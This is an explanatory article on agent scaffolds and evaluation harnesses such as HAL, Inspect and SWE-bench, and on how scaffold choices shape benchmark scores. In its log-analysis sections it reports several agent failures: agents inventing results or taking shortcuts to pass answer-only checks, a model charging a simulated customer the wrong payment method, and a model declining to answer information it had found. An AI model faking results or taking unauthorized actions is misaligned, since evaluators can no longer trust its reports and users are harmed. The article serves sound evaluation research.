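# Standardized agent harnesses and leaderboards: HAL, Inspect and mini-SWE-agent

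## What is an agent scaffold, and why does it affect a model's score?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or opening web pages. It receives the results and continues until it finishes or reaches a limit. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one, and usually publish the score as a percentage next to the model's name. The score also depends on other software, because a language model by itself only turns text into text. This software presents the task, carries out the commands the model writes and ends the session. Two teams that write it differently can get very different scores from the same model.

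Several groups now try to make scores comparable by keeping that software, and the conditions it runs under, as constant as they can. Researchers at Princeton University run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many models on several benchmarks using one shared set of programs. The UK government's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations. The team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, keeps a ranking in which every model uses the same very small program, mini-SWE-agent, and has a command-line shell as its only tool.

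### One agent, one bug

The bug is in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported on GitHub that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the report as an example of a well-posed task. The agent gets the text of the report and a copy of the library from before the fix, and has to change the code so that the function works.

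An agent scaffold is the software around the model. It gives the model prompts and tools, manages its context (the text the model receives at each call) and determines when the model stops. A scaffold can be tiny. *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, a beginners' guide by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, presents one in about 60 lines of Python, and mini-SWE-agent follows the same plan.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt. In the tutorial, the prompt is a few sentences of instruction (put any command inside a marked block, run `exit` to finish) followed by the task. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, more elaborate scaffold from the same group, whose prompt also documents a set of custom commands and includes a worked example of the agent's job. When the researchers removed the example, the share of tasks that GPT-4 Turbo solved fell from 18.0%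 to 16.3%.

The model replies with text. For the SymPy bug, a sensible first reply would be a sentence of reasoning followed by a command that searches the library for the definition of `kernS`. Nothing runs until the scaffold finds the command in the reply, which the tutorial does with a text pattern that must match exactly once. The scaffold also needs a rule for replies that omit the markers or contain two commands. Lieret and colleagues send back a reminder of the correct format and let the model try again. SWE-agent also repeats the request until a valid reply arrives, then deletes all but the first error message from the history. A stricter scaffold could end the attempt at the first malformed reply, which would give a low programming score to a model that programs well but often makes formatting mistakes. Many scaffolds avoid most of these problems with "tool calling", a feature of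 model providers' interfaces through which the model returns its action in a structured form.

Next the scaffold executes the command, using the tools its designer chose. According to its description, mini-SWE-agent has a single tool, the Linux shell bash. Each command runs in a fresh process, so changing directory in one step doesn't affect the next. Yang and colleagues had found the plain shell a bad fit for the models of early 2024, because it offered no simple way to edit a few lines of a file and no feedback after a faulty edit. They built search commands that return at most 50 results, a file viewer that displays 100 lines at a time, and an edit command with a syntax checker that rejects edits containing certain errors. With these tools GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of a 300-task version of SWE-bench, compared with 11.0% with the shell alone. A year later the same team built mini-SWE-agent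 because they judged that better models no longer needed much of this equipment.

Companies that train models also build scaffolds for them, called native scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, Claude Code has separate tools for reading, editing and searching files, as well as a shell, web search and a way to start subagents that take over part of the work.

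The output of the command goes back to the model as an observation. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the earlier conversation each time, and its designer has to decide how much to include. mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole history. SWE-agent keeps the last five outputs in full and shortens each older one to a single line. With GPT-4 Turbo, Yang and colleagues solved 18.0% of tasks this way and 15.0% when they kept the full history. Designers also have to settle small details, such as what happens when a command prints nothing or never finishes. When a command succeeds without output, SWE-agent sends the model a sentence confirming that it ran. If the model opens an interactive text editor, the command never returns. The tutorial's scaffold allows each command 30 seconds and then passes the timeout error to the model, which can try something else.

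The loop then repeats as the model reads the function, changes it, reruns the failing expression and perhaps adds a test. In the tutorial, the model ends the session with the `exit` command, while Claude Code stops as soon as a reply contains no tool call. Most evaluations also set a budget, which limits the money, time, steps or tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) an agent may use on a task. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task and, when an agent reached the limit, submitted whatever edits it had made so far. A budget alone can decide the result. In a short example session in Anthropic's documentation, Claude runs a failing test suite, reads two files, then edits one and reruns the tests successfully. A limit of two tool-using turns would have stopped it just before the edit.

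*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, concludes that the scaffold determines what a model can observe, which actions it may take, where it stores its progress, how its work is checked, and how the system recovers from failures. Any of these can cause a model to fail a task it would otherwise solve.

### From one attempt to a score

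A rollout is one attempt by one system at one task, from first prompt to final answer. A system here means a particular model running in a particular scaffold, such as GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent.

Scoring happens outside the scaffold. For the SymPy bug, a second piece of software applies the agent's changes to the library and runs two groups of tests that the agent never saw. Tests in the first group failed before the original developers' fix and passed after it; one of them checks that `kernS` returns the right result for `(2*x)/(x-1)`. Tests in the second group passed both before and after that fix, and they guard against changes that break something else. The agent succeeds only if all the tests in both groups pass. An evaluation harness is software that gives tasks to agents, runs the agents, records what they do and scores the results.

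Both programs run in an environment, which is the machine, files, installed software and network access that an agent has during a task. OpenAI found that a badly set-up environment could make the tests fail whatever the agent had written. The research organisation Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in the current version of the benchmark because it could validate only those on its own infrastructure (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

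The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves on a single attempt. Pass@k instead counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it can be much higher. A system with a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. According to the SWE-bench website, its full leaderboard includes systems that make several rollouts or review their own candidate solutions. Their results still count as pass@1 because they submit one answer per task, but they make several attempts to reach that answer.

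### SWE-bench Verified

The SymPy bug comes from *SWE-bench*, the benchmark used to gather much of the evidence about scaffolds. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average fix changes 33 of them.

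Jimenez and colleagues got the first results without an agent. They used a search program to pick files that looked relevant, then asked the model to write the whole fix in a single response. Claude 2, the best model they tried, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Some of the failures came from defects in the benchmark. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the hidden test passed only if the new code printed a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the original developers had chosen in a later discussion, which the agent couldn't see. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to look for such defects. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because their tests could reject a correct solution or their descriptions were vague. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of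 the remaining tasks. In the best open-source scaffold that OpenAI tried, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. OpenAI also reports gains within individual difficulty levels, so an easier mix of tasks cannot explain the whole increase.

Scores have since risen from 40% to more than 80% in a single year, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. OpenAI has stopped reporting the benchmark because, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw during training. This is a serious objection to using the scores to measure coding skill. It is a weaker objection to experiments that change only the scaffold, because every scaffold is then tested on a model with the same training.

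### Two meanings of "harness"

Much of the literature uses "harness" for both kinds of software, often without an adjective to show which one is meant. Anthropic distinguishes an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) uses "harness" to mean the scaffold, while *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) uses it to mean the evaluation harness. By May 2026 the confusion was common enough that the AI company Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*.

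The phrase "a standard harness" could refer to HAL, mini-SWE-agent or Inspect, which provide different things. HAL is an evaluation harness that accepts any scaffold with one Python function that takes a task and returns the answers, so two HAL results can come from quite different scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent is a scaffold, so knowing that a result used it doesn't establish who ran the tests or on what machine. Inspect provides both tools for running and scoring evaluations and ready-made agents.

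### How the demand for standards arose

In July 2024, agent research had many leaderboards but few common rules. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three well-known coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with simple baselines. One baseline called GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, and stopped when an answer passed the example tests. Its accuracy matched that of the best of the three agents, within the margin of error. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than this baseline, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. None of the original papers had given cost as a headline result. Because more attempts can raise accuracy on such problems, a ranking by accuracy alone partly reflects how much money was spent running each agent.

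The same paper gives several reasons why published scores were hard to compare or reproduce. Evaluation scripts assumed a certain type of agent, so developers of other types wrote their own scripts. Some benchmarks were designed for language models alone and did not suit agents. One of these, HumanEval, lacks example tests for three of its problems, so some teams dropped those problems and another wrote the missing tests. Runs were so expensive (over $8,000 for SWE-agent on the whole of SWE-bench, if every task used up its limit) that hardly anyone repeated them or published error bars. The test environment could also affect scores. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, a copy of the forum Reddit limits how often a user may post, so an agent that does the posting tasks one after another fails more of them. There were also bugs, and the developers of two agents had counted some failed tasks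 as successes. HAL grew out of this critique, according to the project's page *About HAL*.

### Model or system?

*AI Agents That Matter* also distinguishes between two groups who read benchmark scores. Researchers and model developers want to know whether a change in training made a better model, while companies that build products want to know what to buy and have to consider price. A benchmark that serves the first group can mislead the second. NovelQA, a test of questions about novels, poses all the questions on a book at once, so a model that takes in the whole text has to read it only once. Real users ask one question at a time, so the model would have to reread the book for each question. Looking up relevant passages instead costs half as much as reading the whole book on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much in realistic use.

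With agents the two groups need scores for two different objects. One is the model, which a developer may put into any scaffold. The other is the system, which is what a customer actually runs. A small piece of algebra shows why one number cannot describe both. Write the score of model M in scaffold S as

B(M, S) = μ + m + s + i

where μ is the average over all the models and scaffolds under study, m is how far the model lies above or below that average across scaffolds, s is the same for the scaffold across models, and i is whatever remains. The last term is the model–scaffold interaction, the part of a score due to how well this model suits this scaffold. Suppose two companies each publish a result from their own scaffold. The gap between the results contains the difference in m, the difference in s and the difference in i, and nobody can recover the first of these from the total. Putting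 both models in one scaffold removes s. It does not remove i.

In a hypothetical example, model P scores 60 in scaffold A and 70 in scaffold B, while model Q scores 64 in A and 62 in B. A leaderboard that uses only A ranks Q four points ahead, although P averages two points higher across both scaffolds and a customer who could choose both model and scaffold would pick P in B. Anyone who treats the result from A as a fact about the models has to assume that the interaction between model and scaffold is too small to change the order. A customer who relies on that result has to assume that the scaffold in the product behaves like A.

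Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. That seems too strong, since "better in scaffold A" and "better on average over these scaffolds" are both clear statements about models, though narrower than the claims people usually make. People who assess a model's risks need its score in the best scaffold anyone can build. OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on the 300-task version of SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold. An assessor who had seen only the lower figure would have badly underestimated the model.

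Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models: run all of them in one disclosed scaffold, or run every model in every scaffold of a chosen set and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds. Data for either design hardly existed when HAL began. Kapoor and colleagues went through earlier results for HAL's nine benchmarks and found only two on which four or more of the models on their list had been tested in the same scaffold. On the other seven, comparing four of those models meant mixing scores from different scaffolds or running the tests again.

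## How does the Holistic Agent Leaderboard work, and what did it find?

Few results existed for several models in the same scaffold, so Kapoor and colleagues ran the tests themselves. HAL consists of an evaluation harness that anyone can download and a public website that ranks the results. *About HAL* calls it a third-party platform, and the companies whose models it ranks do not run the tests. According to *SAgE*, the page of the Princeton University research group behind HAL, foundations and Princeton programmes fund the work, and two of those companies, OpenAI and Google, supply credits for using their models.

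### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know how OpenAI's model o3 does on AssistantBench, a set of questions that take a person several minutes of web browsing to answer. One question asks for snowfall figures over a ten-year period. The researcher uses Browser-Use as the scaffold, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser. They type one command that names the scaffold, the model, the benchmark and the kind of machine to use. If HAL has no price on file for the model, the run will not start, because HAL could not calculate the run's cost.

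To connect Browser-Use to HAL, the researcher writes the one Python function that HAL requires, `run(input)`. The function takes a dictionary of tasks and returns a dictionary that maps each task's identifier to an answer. It can call the model once or hundreds of times.

HAL can then run the tasks in three ways. On the researcher's own computer, each task gets a separate folder. For more isolation, HAL can run the tasks in Docker containers, which are sealed packages of software, and set fixed limits on their processor and memory use. For large experiments, it rents hundreds of virtual machines at a time from Microsoft's Azure cloud, one per task. It sets up each machine, uploads the scaffold and the task, starts the `run` function, fetches the logs and deletes the machine. Kapoor and colleagues report that this shortened evaluations from weeks to hours. However, running so many agents at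 once slows some of them down and makes the timing data unreliable, so the leaderboard does not compare agents by speed.

Browser-Use sends its requests to o3 through LiteLLM, an open-source library that converts a single request format into the one each model company uses. To test Claude instead, the researcher changes a setting. A logging tool called Weave records every request and reply and labels it with the task it belongs to. HAL calculates the cost by counting the tokens in these records and multiplying them by the provider's prices, which vary widely. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

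When a run ends, the benchmark's own scoring code compares the answers with the correct ones. The group publishes the score on the website with the full record of the run, which it encrypts so that automated scrapers cannot collect the tasks and answers. For o3 in Browser-Use, the site shows 38.8% accuracy on 33 tasks at a total cost of $15.15.

### Faults along the way

A researcher can run the same scaffold twice under the same settings and still test two different models. On the day DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, Together AI, which hosts open models, began serving it under the old version's name, so results from before and after that day are not comparable. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosting companies, could by default send one call to a copy of a model stored at 8-bit precision and the next to a 4-bit copy. Companies store models at lower precision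 (quantization) to save memory, and results can differ between copies.

Other faults caused technical errors to count as wrong answers. Model companies limit how many requests a customer may send in a given time. If a scaffold hits the limit and neither retries nor reports the error, the scoring code marks the task as failed. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a request option called `stop`, which broke the many scaffolds that relied on it. LiteLLM identified models with adjustable reasoning by checking whether their names matched the pattern of OpenAI's o-series, so at first it left out GPT-5. Kapoor and colleagues repaired the faults they found, partly by rewriting scaffolds so that they would not fail silently. As a result, the scaffolds on HAL sometimes differ from the versions their developers published.

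HAL cannot correct for some differences between models. One is "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem in text before it answers. In HAL, "high" gives Anthropic's models up to 4,096 tokens for this. OpenAI does not publish what "high" means for its models, so nobody can check whether two models at "high" had equal budgets. Some benchmarks also cost thousands of dollars per model, which made repeating them too expensive, so most of HAL's scores come from a single run, with no estimate of how much they would vary between runs.

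### The experiment

The main experiment ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 rollouts, and cost about $40,000. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic; GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI; V3 and R1 from DeepSeek; and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. The team ran three of the models at two levels of reasoning effort each, for a total of twelve configurations. All of these versions date from 2025 and their makers have since replaced them, so the results are more useful as evidence about evaluation than for choosing a model.

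| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Scaffolds in the main analysis | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | answers questions by browsing the web | 33 | Browser-Use | $120 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | reproduces the results of a scientific paper from its code | 45 | CORE-Agent, generalist | $109 |
| GAIA | answers questions that need search and reasoning | 165 | Open Deep Research | $368 |
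| Online Mind2Web | carries out tasks on live websites | 300 | Browser-Use, SeeAct | $452 |
| SciCode | programs scientific algorithms | 65 | SciCode Tool Calling | $203 |
| ScienceAgentBench | analyses and plots scientific data | 102 | SAB Self-Debug | $13 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | fixes software bugs | 50 | SWE-agent, generalist | $326 |
| TAU-bench Airline | handles airline customers' requests | 50 | generalist | $49 |
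| USACO | solves programming-contest problems | 307 | USACO Episodic + Semantic | $79 |

A run here is one configuration in one scaffold attempting a whole benchmark. Most of the scaffolds come from earlier research and suit one benchmark, but the HAL team built the generalist scaffold to work on every benchmark. It makes a new plan every four steps, stops after at most 200 steps, and gives the model web search, a browser, Python, a command-line shell, a file editor and a second model that can describe images.

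The grid has many gaps. The main analysis covers 142 combinations of configuration, scaffold and benchmark, and only three of the nine benchmarks have two scaffolds. On the other six, which have one, the interaction between model and scaffold can't be measured. Some gaps are due to cost. The team estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined, and used the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

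The order of the models also depends heavily on the benchmark. Across pairs of benchmarks, the average rank correlation is 0.46, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation is 0.77 between CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-bench Verified Mini, but only 0.09 between SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO, even though both test programming. Part of this variation may come from the scaffolds, which also differ between benchmarks.

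### Accuracy against cost

HAL plots each system's accuracy against its cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both. Princeton University's *HAL*, the project's website, lists these as the three most accurate systems on AssistantBench, all in Browser-Use:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38.8% | $15.15 |
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | $41.69 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 28.1% | $9.22 |

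GPT-5 has the second-highest accuracy but is not on the frontier, because o3 is more accurate and cheaper. The frontier does include the less accurate o4-mini, since no cheaper model matches its accuracy. A ranking by accuracy alone would put GPT-5 above o4-mini, and a buyer would not see that GPT-5 costs more than o3.

HAL's rule for the frontier is slightly stricter than the usual definition. Kapoor and colleagues keep only the systems that can't be beaten by splitting the tasks at random among several options, including using no agent at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 2.6% for $2.18, the lowest cost of all, so no single system beats it on both accuracy and cost. HAL still leaves it off the frontier because, for the same $2.18, o4-mini could run a random 24% of the tasks, with the rest left undone, for an expected accuracy of 6.6%.

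By this rule, on average, less than a third of the models they tested were on a benchmark's frontier. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven, GPT-5 and o4-mini with low effort for four each, and DeepSeek R1 for none. A system on the frontier may still solve too few problems to be useful. On USACO, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 27.0% of the problems for $1.46, while GPT-5 solved 69.7% for $64.13. Both are on the frontier, but Gemini 2.0 Flash wouldn't suit someone who needs most of the problems solved.

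The frontier also changes with token prices. OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. When the team counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of its eight benchmarks rather than one, so its poor showing on cost is partly due to Anthropic's prices. HAL also overstates the costs of SWE-agent, because it calculates them at full price even though model companies give a discount for text that a scaffold resends (caching). The benchmark's leaderboard page, Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, still has a note about this, and it lets readers enter new token prices and recalculate the ranking.

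### Reasoning effort

More reasoning costs more but did not reliably raise accuracy, as many people had expected it to. Kapoor and colleagues compared 36 pairs of runs that used the same model, scaffold and benchmark and differed only in reasoning effort. In their tables, the higher setting brought no gain in 21 pairs, with accuracy falling in 17 and staying the same in 4, and it raised accuracy in the other 15. In their abstract, they report lower accuracy in the majority of runs, but accuracy fell in fewer than half of the pairs, so the effect looks more inconsistent than harmful.

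Most of the changes were also small. The largest fall was 22 points, for Claude Opus 4.1 on TAU-bench Airline, and the largest rise was 27 points, for o4-mini on USACO. The paper gives o4-mini 30.9% with low effort and 58.0% with high effort, but Princeton University now lists 53.1% and 64.8%, a rise of 12 points.

Small differences between scores may mean little, because the same system can score differently when it is run again. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent scored 54% in one run and 68% in another, a gap of seven tasks out of 50. Only three of the 36 differences in the paper are larger than this gap. The benchmark's leaderboard page gives the average, 61%, but the site's front page shows the better result, 68%. Of the 33 entries on the benchmark's page, 31 have a single run.

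### Specialized and general scaffolds

The specialized scaffold beat the generalist for 9 of the 12 configurations on CORE-Bench Hard and for 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that general scaffolds sacrifice substantial accuracy to work on many benchmarks. Results from runs outside their main analysis were more mixed. The generalist lost all seven comparisons on ScienceAgentBench but won six of nine on GAIA, by as much as 28 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high effort. The three best GAIA results on the website today all come from the generalist. The benefit of a specialized scaffold seems to depend on the particular scaffold used.

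The size of the gap varied so much that it matters more for comparing models than the number of wins. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Opus 4.1 with high effort solved 54% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 46% in the generalist, while o4-mini with low effort solved 54% and 6%. The two models look equal in SWE-agent, but o4-mini looks nearly useless in the generalist. o3 solved 23 of the 50 tasks in SWE-agent and none in the generalist, where its run cost $586, more than any other. Its score of zero probably reflects a mismatch with the scaffold rather than a lack of programming skill.

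The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons on these two benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems, because half of the comparisons are with SWE-agent, whose costs HAL overstates, and because an agent that fails early also spends little. For example, with o4-mini at high effort, the generalist's run cost $32 and solved one task, while SWE-agent's cost $248 and solved 25, or about $10 per solved task.

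### Two scaffolds for the web

The clearest sign that different models suit different scaffolds comes from Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks and two web scaffolds. Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library, and SeeAct works from screenshots.

| Model | Browser-Use | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% ($1,577) | 36.7% ($246) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% ($926) | 28.3% ($292) |
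| GPT-5 | 32.0% ($736) | 42.3% ($171) |
| o3 | 29.0% ($372) | 39.0% ($259) |
| o4-mini, high effort | 20.0% ($298) | 32.0% ($229) |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% ($237) | 30.3% ($271) |

Kapoor and colleagues summarize the pattern as Claude models doing better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, and it is also the only OpenAI model in the table that is not a reasoning model, so the difference may depend as much on reasoning as on which company made the model.

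Claude Sonnet 4 beats GPT-5 by 8 points in Browser-Use and loses to it by almost 6 in SeeAct. These four scores can be broken down with the formula from the previous section, B = μ + m + s + i. Their average, μ, is 37.75. Averaged over the two scaffolds, Sonnet 4 is 0.6 points above μ and GPT-5 is 0.6 below, which gives the model term m. The interaction term i, which measures the fit between model and scaffold, is +3.4 points for Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use and GPT-5 in SeeAct, and −3.4 for the other two pairings. For these two models, i is more than five times as large as m. Each pairing was run only once, so i also includes chance variation, but several models from each company show the same split.

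Costs differ even more than accuracy. In the paper's example, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, about nine times as much, though their accuracy differed by only about two points. The comparison is a useful warning to buyers, but it overstates the effect of the scaffold because the two systems also use different models. Sonnet 4 cost 6.4 times as much in Browser-Use as in SeeAct and scored 3.3 points higher. GPT-5 cost 4.3 times as much in Browser-Use and scored 10 points lower.

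### What the logs showed

HAL's records of the runs show how agents reached their answers, which scores do not, but they contain 2.5 billion tokens, far more than a research team can read. Kapoor and colleagues therefore used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that uses a language model to answer set questions about transcripts. One question for AssistantBench was whether the agent checked its main result against a second independent source. GPT-5 answered such questions for 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks. The researchers then read samples of the transcripts Docent had flagged, at least 30 for each of three questions, and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not check the unflagged transcripts, so Docent may have missed cases.

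In eight of roughly 400 AssistantBench rollouts, the agent came across the correct answer online, either in a copy of the benchmark on the website Hugging Face or in a research paper. This was possible because HAL used the public part of the benchmark. In two of the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent saw the answer but did not use it.

Another shortcut was to invent results. Kirgis (2025), a member of the HAL team, showed a CORE-Bench case in the talk *The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL)* in which DeepSeek V3 was supposed to reproduce a paper's results. It failed to run the document that generates them and wrote a fixed value as its answer. In another case, o4-mini had to report something from a figure, but it searched the code for the axis label instead of running the code to produce the figure. Scoring code that checks only the final answer would accept either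 shortcut if the value happened to be right.

Scores also don't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. In TAU-bench Airline, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a simulated customer whose budget was $1,000. An agent that did nothing would have scored the same zero, although an airline would much prefer that outcome.

According to the paper's summary, agents met at least one barrier in their environment or scaffold in roughly 40% of failed tasks, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a software package that would not install. The rate was 40% of failed tasks on CORE-Bench, 44% on SciCode and 56% on AssistantBench, compared with 11%, 28% and 2% of successful tasks. The gap on AssistantBench is partly due to how barriers were defined, because Docent's question for that benchmark covered only runs that ended without a final answer, which rarely earn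 any credit.

These percentages don't measure how many failures better equipment would have prevented, because an agent that gets past a broken package may still fail at the next step. To measure that, researchers would have to return each rollout to the moment of the fault, fix the fault and let the agent continue, which the HAL team could not afford. The team fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences between benchmarks, models and tasks. Encountering a barrier was associated with 45% lower odds of success, and checking one's own work with 87% higher odds. Both are correlations, and agents may, for example, check their work more often when a task is going well.

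Barriers can distort a ranking because models choose different commands and websites and so run into different faults. Instructions can also affect models unequally. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 took this so literally that it sometimes declined to answer even when it had found the information, which lowered its accuracy. The benchmark also asks for a blank answer when an agent cannot find the information, while the Browser-Use scaffold asks for a text answer and a separate marker for failure. Some models followed the scaffold and explained why they were not answering, and the scoring code marked the explanation as a wrong answer. With high effort, Opus 4.1 scored 13.8% on AssistantBench for $780, about a third of o3's accuracy at 51 times the cost. An unknown part of that gap is due to the conflict between the two sets of instructions.

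### The leak in TAU-bench

The most serious fault was in the agent scaffold that TAU-bench's developers publish with their benchmark. This scaffold shows the model a few worked examples before each task. After spending about $1,000 running models in it, the HAL team learned from the log analysis that the file of examples included tasks from the test itself. The team discarded all the accuracy results from this scaffold.

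Standardization did not make the comparison valid, because every model ran in the same scaffold on the same tasks with the same leak. The leak could also have distorted the ranking, since some models may copy from examples more readily than others. The accuracy figures alone did not reveal it.

Dropping the scaffold left only the generalist scaffold on TAU-bench Airline, where o4-mini with high effort scored 18%. Princeton University has since added a scaffold called TAU-bench Tool Calling, with which the same model scores 56%, equal to the best Claude result on the benchmark. The leak did not affect the paper's generalist results, in which Claude models took the first six places, but those results badly underestimated at least one of OpenAI's models.

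### HAL since the paper

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted the HAL paper for 2026. The HAL website now lists 26,597 rollouts. In the paper, the team planned to spend two years adding harder benchmarks, newer models and stronger scaffolds, and some of this happened in late 2025. On 3 December 2025, the team announced on its Princeton University *Insights* page that CORE-Bench was solved, after a rerun with Claude Code as the scaffold.

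According to a notice on the site as of November 2026, the team has paused updates with new models and is working on agent reliability. This work has produced *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which rates agents on qualities such as consistency between runs. Others can still use the evaluation harness. The newest model among the top results on the site's front page is Claude Opus 4.5, which the team first tested in November 2025.

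## What does the Inspect framework standardize, and what does it leave to the evaluator?

Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024 and now develops with Meridian Labs, standardizes how an evaluation is structured and how each run is recorded. The evaluator still chooses the prompt, the tools, the limits and most other things that affect a score, so two teams using Inspect can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Inspect has no leaderboard, whereas HAL's team chose the benchmarks, scaffolds and settings for its leaderboard and ran the models itself.

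### Building an evaluation

Every Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The framework's main documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, includes an example that evaluates an agent on capture-the-flag exercises in about twenty lines of Python. In these hacking puzzles, the player has to find a hidden string, the flag, on a computer.

The dataset is a list of samples, and each sample is one task for the agent. A sample has an input (the description of the puzzle) and a target (the flag), and it can list files for Inspect to copy onto the agent's machine. The solver produces the answer. It can be a single model call for a simple question, but for a puzzle like this it is an agent, so the scaffold goes in the solver. The scorer compares the answer with the target, and in this example it accepts any submission that contains the flag.

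The evaluator names the model only when starting the run, with a command such as `inspect eval ctf.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna`. The evaluator can therefore use the same file to test models from more than 20 providers.

Scorers can treat models unequally. Inspect can use a language model to grade free-text answers, and by default the model under test grades its own. Comparing two models this way also changes the grader unless the evaluator specifies a common one. A strict scorer can also penalize a model for how it formats its answers. Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions where random guessing would give 25%. The model often failed to write its answer in the required form, and the scorer gave no credit for those replies.

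Three capture-the-flag examples in the institute's documentation show how much the framework leaves to the evaluator. All three agents have a shell and may submit up to three answers. One also has a to-do list, another can run Python and the third has a text editor. Their prompts differ, and only the agent with Python has a limit on messages. A model could score differently in each example, even though all three follow Inspect's format.

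### The built-in agent

The three examples use the same built-in scaffold, `react()`. It is named after ReAct (reasoning and acting), a 2022 method in which a model repeatedly reasons about what to do, calls a tool and observes the output. The UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* recommends it as the baseline for more complex agents and notes that it is surprisingly hard to build one that beats it over a varied set of tasks.

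The default `react()` prompt tells the model to reason before it acts and to call a `submit` tool when it has an answer. Some scaffolds, including Claude Code, treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the attempt. `react()` instead sends a standard message telling the model to use its best judgement and continue, or to submit. This helps when a model announces a command but doesn't make the tool call. An evaluator can rewrite the message, or can remove the `submit` tool so that the agent stops at the first reply without a tool call.

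By default, the model can submit only one answer. If the evaluator allows three, Inspect scores each submission as it arrives and lets the model continue after a wrong one. The resulting score is closer to pass@3 than to pass@1, even though the agent makes only one rollout.

Two other defaults affect some models more than others. The attempt ends when the conversation fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, so a model with a smaller window may get a shorter attempt. The evaluator can avoid this by letting the agent drop or summarize older messages. `react()` also doesn't retry when a model refuses a request, according to the UK AI Security Institute's reference page, but an evaluator can set it to do so. This default matters most for security tasks, where some models refuse at random when a request is close to the limit of what their provider allows.

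### The sandbox

A model that can run any command could damage the evaluator's computer, so Inspect runs the commands in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Each sample gets its own sandbox, so one attempt can't interfere with another. Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests.

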